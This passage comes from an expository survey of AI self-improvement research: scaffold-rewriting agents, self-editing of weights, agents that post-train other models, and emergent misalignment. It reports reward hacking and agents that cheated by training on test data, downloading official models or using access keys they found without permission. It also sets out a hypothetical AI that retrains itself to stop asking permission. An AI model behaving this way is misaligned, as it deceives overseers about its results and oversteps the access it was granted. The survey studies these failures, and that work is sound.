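However, an agent with a high score doesn't always produce good descendants. One agent might score 50 per cent by using many special cases that make its code hard to change, while another with tidier code scores 45 per cent but has descendants that reach 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This comes closer than the agent's own score to measuring how good it is as a starting point for improvement.

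In November 2026, Ren and colleagues compared the two systems from the same starting agent, which solved 60.0 per cent of 60 tasks from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin version reached 86.7 per cent and the Huxley version 88.3, a difference of one task, but the Huxley version took 16 hours instead of 43. Each used about 800 task attempts. The reported rates imply that the Huxley version tried about 59 edits and the Darwin version about 25, so the Huxley version's main advantage here was using fewer attempts on each edit.

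### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit every part of the process that improves it. Before each edit, a model receives a fixed prompt containing the agent's code, the record of a failed task, and a request for one general improvement to the agent's coding ability. The approach works because coding tasks and self-editing require similar skills. An agent whose job was to write poetry could get much better at it without getting any better at editing code.

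Hyperagents, which appeared in March 2026, don't rely on that similarity. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can change the program's prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it organises calls to the model. It can't change the model, the test tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

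Zhang and colleagues gave the system two jobs at once. One was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. During development the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores on held-out tests over five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
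|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompts adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Keeping the meta agent fixed removed the whole gain in paper review and about half of it in robot rewards. The zero scores in paper review exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format and the fixed meta agent usually failed to correct even that in 100 rounds. Beating such a weak improver doesn't prove much. The hand-adapted system is a fairer comparison, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. But the hyperagents did not need the human help, which is useful.

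A further experiment tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze their meta agents, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a grader for solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They measured how far the best grader's test score exceeded the first one's. The median gain was zero for both the original meta agent and meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin system. The hyperagents from the earlier runs gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

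Good research habits seem to be what carried over. The hyperagents had written themselves a log of each generation's scores and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, they recorded that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and proposed combining its critical reasoning with generation 64's better balance. In a later entry, they noted that the next changes had overcorrected and that the agent was now accepting 94 per cent of papers.

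This is good evidence that an agent can improve its improver, at least from a poor start. Experience gave the hyperagents a head start, but the advantage did not grow. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

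The hierarchical agent that Zhou describes had similarly mixed results. On four text-based games, its final score was 4 to 19 points higher when it could edit its editing strategy than when that strategy was fixed. The agent had practised on the same games, though with new random starting positions. On held-out puzzles from another game, the editable strategy made almost no difference: 0.98 against 1.00 on one set, 1.00 against 0.96 on another and 0.36 against 0.34 on the hardest. Two of those sets left hardly any room for improvement, so this doesn't show that the better strategy was useless on other games.

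### Eight days of AIDE²

Fixing software faults is only a small part of improving an AI system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI, describes AIDE², a system of AI research agents with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget. Its task might be to train a more accurate model. It tries one change after another and submits the version it considers best. In the outer loop, a second research agent rewrites the first one's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it earns a higher grade than any earlier version.

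The inner agent sees its scores on one set of data, but the system grades it on private data. This precaution mattered because about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the visible data.

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent made 99 proposals and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

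Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four held-out benchmarks. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of work on real research code. In WeatherBench 2 the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that played no part in the run. The units differ, but higher is always better:

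| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-built one on ALE-Bench. The two were level on FML-Bench, and the final agent's lead on MLE-Bench was about the size of the measurement error. Its lead on the weather model was large, but that result comes from a single problem and three attempts, and the human-built agent's results varied widely. The final agent's improvement over the starting agent is more consistent, but the starting agent was a cut-down version of an older one, so it may have been easy to improve. Between steps 47 and 85, only the ALE-Bench score rose by much.

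One of the main changes was to how the agent searches for solutions. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent has five named strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually picks the strategy with the best record, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy, so it can change approach when one stops working without discarding a good solution.

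The agent's memory also changed. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, and some of its runs ended early because the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and adds up to three recurring error messages if at least 15 per cent of its recent attempts have crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

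Selecting agents by score could also encourage reward hacking, and one self-modifying agent has raised its score without fixing the fault it was meant to fix. To test for this, Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, timed the code in isolation, and then put it into real training programs. They counted it as reward hacking if the code seemed at least slightly faster in isolation but crashed in the real program or lost more than half of its advantage there. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 39 per cent at step 47 and 32 per cent at step 85, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent.

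Those percentages represent 21, 15 and 12 of 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, particularly since nothing in the run rewarded it, but the lead over the human-built agent is only three cases. The counts include both code that exploited the isolated test and code that happened to suit it. Nobody knows which rewrites were responsible for the fall. One possible cause is an instruction, now in every request for code, to prefer solutions that will hold up on unseen data.

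The final agent also repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it, but the repair presumably raised the agent's grade on that task without making it any better at research.

### The ignition test

The eight-day run doesn't show whether AIDE² produced a better improver, because the human-built agent made every edit. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each step edits the most recently accepted version. In the notation for recursive improvement introduced at the start, X changed seven times while the improver, I, stayed the same. For the loop to speed itself up, the improved agent has to be better at running the outer loop than the agent that improved it.

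Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they called the ignition test. They promoted the agent from step 47 to the outer loop and gave it 50 steps to improve a copy of itself. They also gave the human-built agent 50 steps to improve the same copy, and ran each arm three times. The average final grade was 0.780 with the promoted agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The result is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge, though the promoted agent was not obviously worse at the job.

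The one hint in its favour was that its average grade came close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent's took about 40. An improver that was twice as fast would be an important discovery, but with three runs for each agent, one or two lucky early finds could produce the same difference.

The final grades may also have been a poor way to detect a difference. The original run ended at 0.778, almost exactly where both arms did. All of them used the same tasks and budgets, so 0.78 may be close to the most that scaffold changes can achieve under those conditions. If so, a good improver and a mediocre one would end at the same grade and differ only in how quickly they reached it.

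Noise makes any difference harder to detect. A rewrite's grade varies because the inner agent's search goes differently each time and because the scores of its solutions vary too. The outer loop compares these grades and builds on the rewrite with the best one. If a useless rewrite wins with a lucky grade, later steps edit that version and have to beat its inflated grade, so they may reject a real improvement.

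The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of progress. If all 99 rewrites had been worthless and the grades had varied purely by chance, about four would still have set a new record. The size of the rise is stronger evidence. If grades for the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of 99 worthless rewrites would typically come out about 0.0125 ahead. That is far less than the total rise of 0.075 but slightly more than the average accepted step of 0.011. The run as a whole therefore made real progress, though any single accepted step might be due to chance.

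In the ignition test, each run of 50 of these noisy steps produces one data point. If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, reliably detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 63 runs in each arm. At the pace of the original run, 50 steps take about four days, so the whole test would need roughly 500 days of running time. Many runs could happen at once, but each would still cost money, and Srikanth and colleagues say they stopped at three because of cost.

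The results were more positive for MetaRSI-v1, which tested much the same question and found that its revised improver outperformed the old one. Neither result shows whether the improvement would continue. To speed itself up, a loop would have to pass the ignition test repeatedly, with each promoted agent producing a successor that was even better at the job, and AIDE² promoted an agent only once.

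### Choosing edits without scores

Testing every edit takes a lot of computation and can select for the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues asked whether an agent could choose its edits by reading them. In their system, ELITE, the model looks for weaknesses in the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and applies each one separately to the same parent agent. It then compares the seven programs and writes a new agent that combines the compatible changes. In one case it combined a tool for reading a command's complete output with another that reported whether the command had succeeded. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs, but task scores don't affect the choice of edits.

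ELITE raised the starting agent's score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, nearly as large a gain as the Darwin and Huxley systems made. It took about five hours and cost $8, compared with $45 for Darwin and $30 for Huxley. On other benchmarks it did better than either. On a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where all three started at 64.0 per cent, ELITE reached 73.3. The Darwin and Huxley versions had gained nearly 30 points on the Pro tasks, but they scored only 63.3 and 65.3 on these, which they hadn't practised on.

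That casts some doubt on results from agents that practise on a small set of tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found in the original Darwin Gödel Machine study that their agents' new features carried over to other benchmarks. The result from a variant of ELITE is consistent with the comparison by Ren and colleagues. This variant tested the seven programs on 30 tasks in each round and kept the one with the best score. Its final agent reached 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than the standard version elsewhere. The variant was run only once.

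Without the simple checks, the agent fell below its starting score on all three benchmarks. Reading the code didn't always lead to the right choice either. In one run, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse. The first update raised its score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent, and the other four together added only 5 points. The method also depends on the scaffold being readable, and a model can't read its own weights in the same way.

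### The limits of a frozen model and a fixed test

A scaffold can only bring out abilities that the model already has. Zhou's agent barely improved on the hardest game, scoring zero before it rewrote its code and 0.2 per cent afterwards. It had very few successes to learn from because the model was too weak for the game.

The effect of a good scaffold also depends on the model. On ALE-Bench, the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with AIDE²'s final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. But on MLE-Bench, the final scaffold did not improve Fable 5's performance. Strong models can still gain, however. ELITE raised the score of an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro.

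Replacing the model can easily improve an agent more than rewriting its scaffold does. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 rounds to get from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. When Ren and colleagues put a 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, into the same simple starting scaffold, it scored 64 per cent before any rewriting. They used a different selection of tasks, so the comparison is rough. But the newer model came from a training run, and experiments in which an agent edits only its scaffold don't show whether it could carry out or improve such a run.

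Even a real gain in score may not reflect greater ability. Zhou cites work finding that automatic scaffold rewriting may do no better than giving the original agent more computation on each task. Srikanth and colleagues control for this by giving every version the same budget. That budget excludes the eight days of searching, so their comparison measures how efficient the finished agent is, not whether the search was worthwhile.

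A fixed test also makes acceleration hard to see. No agent can score above 100 per cent, so its scores must level off even if its ability is growing ever faster. An agent that halved its failures every round would go from 60 per cent to 80, 90 and then 95, and its gains would seem to be shrinking. The large early gains and small late gains in these experiments are therefore not good evidence about whether improvement is accelerating. A more informative test would give successive improvers the same starting agent and measure how much work each needs to reach the same result. The hyperagent transfer experiment and the ignition test both come close to this.

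People also chose the tasks, the scores and the rules for accepting an edit, and the agents could change almost none of them. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed in the hyperagent experiments for safety and to make runs comparable, but they accept that this limits how far the system can improve itself. Human researchers regularly decide that a benchmark has become too easy or was measuring the wrong thing. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could make that decision well.

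## Experiments with changing a model's weights, architecture and training

An agent can read its scaffold, find the function it wants to improve and rewrite it. A model's weights are harder to edit this way because a single weight means nothing without the millions of others that act alongside it. Answering politely in French, for example, draws on a vast number of weights, each of which also helps with other tasks. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) explains that a single unit can take part in several unrelated patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. According to the paper, a model's general abilities lie in how one pattern leads to another, not in particular weights.

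Anyone who changes a model's weights, including the model itself, has to work indirectly. They train the model on examples, or calculate a change that should have the intended effect, and then test the resulting model.

### Tools for changing a trained model

Fine-tuning is the most general tool. It adjusts the weights as the original training did, but on prompts and good answers that a developer has chosen. The less probable the model finds a good answer, the larger the error. The algorithm applies

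new weight = old weight − η × slope of the error

to every weight, and repeats this for batch after batch of examples. The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Too high a learning rate can make a model fail at tasks it could already do. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to recognise a Chinese text's stance on an issue. With a learning rate of one ten-millionth, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97 per cent of the correct answers it had previously given on other tests. With a rate a hundred times higher, it lost 2 points on the new task and kept only 33 per cent of those answers. A model can also lose correct answers while its overall accuracy hardly changes. In another run, 3.56 per cent of the answers went from right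 to wrong and 3.61 per cent went from wrong to right.

Instead of fine-tuning every weight, a developer can alter only part of a model. Niu and colleagues list options such as the layers that rescale numbers as they pass through, or a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin tables to each large table of weights, W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has only 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8 per cent as many. A developer can store the adapter as a separate file and detach it later, or merge it into the weights by permanently adding BA to W.

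Activation steering changes a model's internal activity but not its weights. To steer a model towards honesty, a researcher might record its activity while it processes honest statements and then dishonest ones, average each set, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. The difference is a direction, v, which lists how much more or less active each unit tends to be when the text is honest. While the model runs, the program replaces the activity h at some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering and setting it to zero restores the original model.

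Fact editing aims at a single item, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes how the methods ROME and MEMIT calculate changes directly instead of training on examples. They treat one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as a lookup table. The activity pattern k for "Eiffel Tower" goes in, and a pattern that leads to "Paris" comes out. The editor finds a pattern v that leads to "Rome" instead, and then ROME changes the layer's weights by

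ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the patterns that normally enter the layer. Multiplying W + ΔW by k gives exactly v, as intended, and including C reduces the change's effect on common patterns. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of patterns worth preserving. Because this is only a sample, some damage still occurs.

Merging combines whole models. If several were fine-tuned from the same starting weights θ₀, a developer can add up their differences from it:

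θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

where each λ is a chosen strength. The shared start matters because the order of units in a network is arbitrary. Two networks trained separately might recognise the same thing with unit 12 and unit 3,051, and averaging them would blend unrelated units. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to choose the merging recipe. They combined a Japanese language model with two mathematical ones, which scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent on mathematics problems in Japanese. The merged model scored 52.0. No theory predicted that recipe, and the search found it by testing many others.

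### Models that write their own lessons

A model can use these tools to help change itself, most commonly by producing its own training data. Liu and colleagues trace this method back to STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reached the right answer and trains on them. In the more recent Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a program checks the solutions by running code. In both systems, people set the rule for turning the data into new weights.

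SEAL lets a model write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model short encyclopedia passages and asked it to write a "self-edit" for each, which in this experiment was a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program trained an adapter on the list, then asked the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model on the self-edits that led to better answers, so that it would write more like them.

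The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing the passage, and only 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Adding self-edits that the model wrote without practice raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of practice at writing them raised it to 47.0 per cent. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a score of 46.3 per cent. The model did get better at teaching itself, but later rounds of practice added little.

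In SEAL's other test, a small model chose its own learning rate, number of training passes and ways of varying the examples for visual puzzles. It solved none of the puzzles without updates. With self-edits, it succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts before practice and 72.5 per cent (29 of 40) after. With settings chosen by people, it solved all the puzzles, but there were only eight, picked because they could be solved with those settings.

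SEAL is a clear case of a model changing itself, but within narrow bounds. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, whereas SEAL's contain only training data and settings. People supplied the passages, the questions and the code that applied each update. The process is also slow, because judging each self-edit requires training and testing a separate version of the model. That takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours on one machine.

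### Forgetting

The 47.0 per cent figure comes from starting afresh with each passage. A mind that learned from its experience would have to keep each update and build on it. When Zweiger and colleagues tried this, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, measured how much self-editing models forget. After 100 updates in a row, a model trained by SEAL's method could answer only 1.3 per cent of the questions about earlier passages. Their own system, SCoL, has the model choose up to 10 of its 28 layers to update, and rewards it for remembering as well as for learning. It scored 20.5 per cent, still below the 28.2 per cent that the original model scored on the same passages without any updates.

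Choosing which layers to update did not help much with memory either. Always updating the last 10 layers retained 20.1 per cent, though SCoL was better at answering questions about a passage it had just learned (35.4 per cent against 28.8). SCoL is only partly self-editing, because a separate frozen model wrote the training text.

A model's later training affects how much it forgets of what it learned earlier. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts into a model one at a time, merging an adapter into the weights after each. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When every lesson only repeated its fact, the final model answered 1 per cent of the questions about earlier facts correctly. When each lesson used 24 varied examples, including questions and everyday consequences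 of the fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly.

They then tested varied and repetitive lessons separately for the first fact and for the ten that followed. Retention was about 46 per cent when the later lessons were varied and about 8 per cent when they were repetitive, whichever kind of lesson had taught the first fact. Even when the model now failed every question about an old fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 per cent of the boost in likelihood that training had given it. Some forgetting therefore seems to be a failure to use information the model still has.

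A model can rehearse its old abilities while it learns new ones. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz had a frozen copy of a 4-billion-parameter model write practice questions and answers from four older tasks, and mixed them into the new lessons. Accuracy on other tasks, which the practice didn't cover, rose by 1.1 points instead of falling by 4.3, and the model learned the new task equally well. When there was room for only two of the four older tasks, the model chose them slightly better than chance, but smaller models did not. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) found that a related method, which uses the model's own answers to scale down harmful weight changes, also worked better in larger models. Bigger models may be better at protecting their old abilities, although these experiments were small by current standards.

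Rehearsal can't give a model unlimited room for new facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a method that confines updates to a bounded space so that the compressed model file never changes. After four updates of 500 facts each, the model kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first set. Each update used up a constant fraction of the remaining space, and at that rate 90 per cent of the space would be gone within twelve updates.

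Direct fact editing has the same problem, but the damage is harder to detect. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five combinations of model and editing method after 1,000 successive edits. Three had fallen to around 25 per cent, the level of chance, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The edits themselves still tested as 100 per cent successful. A digital mind that checked only whether each new fact had gone in would miss the loss of most of its general knowledge.

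Other results are less dire, and it isn't clear which are typical. AlphaEdit was among the methods that collapsed at 1,000 edits, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) tested it on other models with up to 10,000 edits and found a gradual decline. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a method that picks different layers for different facts. After 10,000 edits with this method, scores on most tests stayed close to the original model's, while scores with older methods dropped sharply after 5,000. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every method declined eventually, and ROME's success rate fell from 80 per cent to zero. Better methods evidently allow thousands more edits before performance declines, but the limit depends on the model and the settings in ways nobody can yet predict.

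A digital mind that only needs to remember something is usually better off writing it to a file, which avoids all these problems. In another test, SCoL absorbed long documents piece by piece, then answered questions about them without the text. On the longest documents it scored 37.0 per cent, against 36.0 for the unedited model with a summary in its prompt. With 20 documents, that gap is too small to show a real difference.

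### Agents that train other models

Most of the models that edited their own weights were small, because training a large model hundreds of times is expensive. The strongest models were used in experiments where they trained other models instead.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave AI agents a base model (one that has had pre-training but no post-training), a benchmark to improve on and ten hours with one Nvidia H100 chip. There were four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. The agents chose their own data and methods, and the researchers compared the results with the official versions that the base models' developers had made. These are the scores for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026:

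| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Short Python programs | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

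The agent closed about a third of the gap, but even that overstates its success, because a base model often fails by not answering in the required format. With a few worked examples in its prompt and no training, a base model averages 18.1 and beats the agent's models on school mathematics (45.0) and Python (31.5).

The agents did best on narrow targets with a clear score. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because Google's version also has to handle other tasks. But the agent took only ten hours on one chip, while official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours.

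Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official version instead of training their own, or using access keys they came across to generate data without permission. The benchmark gives such runs the base model's score.

By November the scores were higher. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, measured 36.4 for the agent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a revised version of the benchmark. They also used a shorter version with a more telling scale:

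score = (trained model − base model) ÷ (official version − base model)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching or beating the human-made version. DeepSeek's average was 0.63. Some of the progress since March comes from the scaffold. All the agents in this comparison used AutoTrainess, which *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes as giving agents structured interfaces that incorporate human training expertise. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2 with AutoTrainess, compared with 20.2 in March.

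Gao and colleagues also trained an agent to train models better. They collected 324 successful sessions in which leading models had trained smaller ones, and fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on them. Its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's. In the notation of the opening section, this changes I, the improver, through its weights. But people organised the training, and the model learned from stronger ones. Nobody has tested whether it could now train a better version of itself.

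Real post-training has to improve many abilities at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve a model in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science together. In each of five rounds, the agent gathered training data, fine-tuned a model and saw its scores on one set of tests. A held-out set provided the final result, which was compared with the starting model's, not with that of a human-made version. Claude Code running Opus 5 did best, raising the average score by 2.3 points, a relative gain of 9.2 per cent. The average rose by 0.6 points with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol and fell by 0.3 with the third agent.

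The largest gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.7 to 38.5 per cent, partly because it learned to end its answers with the letter of an option. Mathematics scores generally fell. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best version came before the last round, so the agents kept training after it had stopped helping. They also searched for fewer new datasets as the rounds went by.

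In both benchmarks, the agent was a large model that trained a separate, probably hundreds of times smaller model rather than altering its own weights, and it used public data and well-known methods. Newer agents would presumably score higher, but a leading model training one as capable as itself would also have to find data that taught it something it didn't already know.

### Changing the architecture

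New designs usually need retraining because each layer's weights have adapted to the numbers that the previous layer produces. If those numbers change, the later weights no longer suit their inputs. This is why the Solar team had to train nearly all of its redesigned model again.

A transformer can often still work with a layer missing, because each layer adds a small correction to a running total instead of replacing it. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that, with brief fine-tuning afterwards, they could remove up to half the layers of some open models without scores on question-answering tests collapsing. Such tests don't detect every loss, but the result suggests that many middle layers do similar work.

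A model can also be enlarged by copying its layers. In 2023 Dahyun Kim and colleagues at the company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. It performed worse than the original at first, then improved with further pre-training. Inserting new layers whose output weights are all zero avoids the initial drop. These layers add nothing to the running total, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original until training changes those weights, and any improvement comes from that training.

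Automated architecture search tries out many neural network designs. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's version, published in 2016, had one network propose designs for others and rewarded it according to how well they performed after training. It trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips to find a good one for recognising small images. Later methods needed far less computation because they let candidate designs share weights. In 2019, however, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search with shared weights did about as well as leading methods on two standard tasks. Much of the methods' success was due to people having already confined the search to sensible designs.

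Architecture search can also start from an existing model. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia built a set of substitutes for each layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that needed less computation, trained each substitute to imitate the layer it would replace, and searched for the best combination. The resulting model had 51 billion parameters, ran about twice as fast and kept 98 per cent of the original's accuracy. It needed 45 billion tokens of training, about 0.3 per cent of what the original had used. So a digital mind that only wanted to do the same things faster might streamline its own architecture with fairly little training. Testing whether a new design could learn things the old one couldn't would still take a large training run.

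### Changing the training procedure

A learning rule is ordinary code, so in this case an AI system can read what it is editing. Finding out whether an edit helps is difficult because it requires training a model with the edited rule.

One solution is to work on parts that can be tested quickly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and their scores. Google's Gemini models generate changes to some of the best programs, and AlphaEvolve tests the results automatically and adds the good ones to the collection. It sped up code that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training by 23 per cent, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

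This is a real loop in which a model helps to train its successor, but each round adds very little. A faster way to multiply numbers gives the same answers, so it is easy to check, but the successor only takes less computing time to train and is no more capable.

Searches have also found changes to how models learn. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to find Lion, a rule for adjusting weights that is simpler than the usual one and uses less memory. In some image tasks it reached the same accuracy with a fifth of the pre-training computation, but its advantage on language models was smaller. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from Sakana AI similar to AlphaEvolve, found a new way to spread work evenly among the experts in models like Kimi K3.

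More recent work tests whether general-purpose agents can develop training methods. Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an agent has to write, debug and run a whole reinforcement-learning procedure, and Wang and colleagues mention another in which it redesigns the training algorithm. In both, a procedure that does best in a short trial may fail in a long one. A small trial can miss faults such as the instability that the Kimi team had to correct in the Muon rule.

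### When a narrow lesson spreads

Besides making a model forget, training can add behaviour that nobody asked for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't requested and wasn't told about. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and about 6 per cent on a broader set. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

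*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that, in the study's control, the effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course. The models apparently learned from what the examples implied about the character of whoever was answering, not from the code itself.

The effect doesn't depend on code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work that produced it with bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice, and once with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible. Steering can also cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Such percentages need some caution because, as *Not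 All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, they change substantially when a different judge marks the same answers. The paper also distinguishes models trained on insecure code, which tend to seek control and violate privacy, from those trained on wrong advice, which tend to give harmful recommendations.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes that a model can become generally bad more easily than it can become bad only in the code it writes. The broad change fits the examples with less error and is more stable. The persona study offers direct evidence for something similar. It found that a shared pattern of activity, present before any fine-tuning, was behind misbehaviour in four unrelated fields. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding the pattern to an untouched model produced the misalignment. This is a good test of cause and effect, but rival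 explanations rest on other models and data, and no one has yet compared them all under the same conditions.

Undoing the change is harder than making it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code were then trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They did much better on the standard questions, but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original code examples. Steering the 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty made it more honest than it had been originally, but only reduced its rate of misaligned answers to between 21 and 24 per cent. In the persona study, editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition.

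A mind that trains itself to change one of its motives may change others too. Suppose an AI system decides that it asks for permission too often, and trains itself on 6,000 transcripts in which it goes ahead without asking. It wants to change one habit, but it may learn that it is the sort of system that ignores people's wishes, and it might then start to withhold bad news or exceed its budget. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found a milder version of this effect, in which training models on a deliberately chosen narrow stance gave them a broad ideology that nobody had intended.

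The security-course control suggests that training might leave other behaviour unchanged if the transcripts showed users who had already given their permission. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used other people's data, not motives that a model had chosen for itself. The system would also need to test behaviour unrelated to the habit it meant to change, because a test of how often it asks permission would show complete success even if the training had altered other behaviour. Nobody knows whether changes to motives would spread in the same way in an upload, although synapses in a brain also take part in many functions.

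### Cost, predictability and reversal

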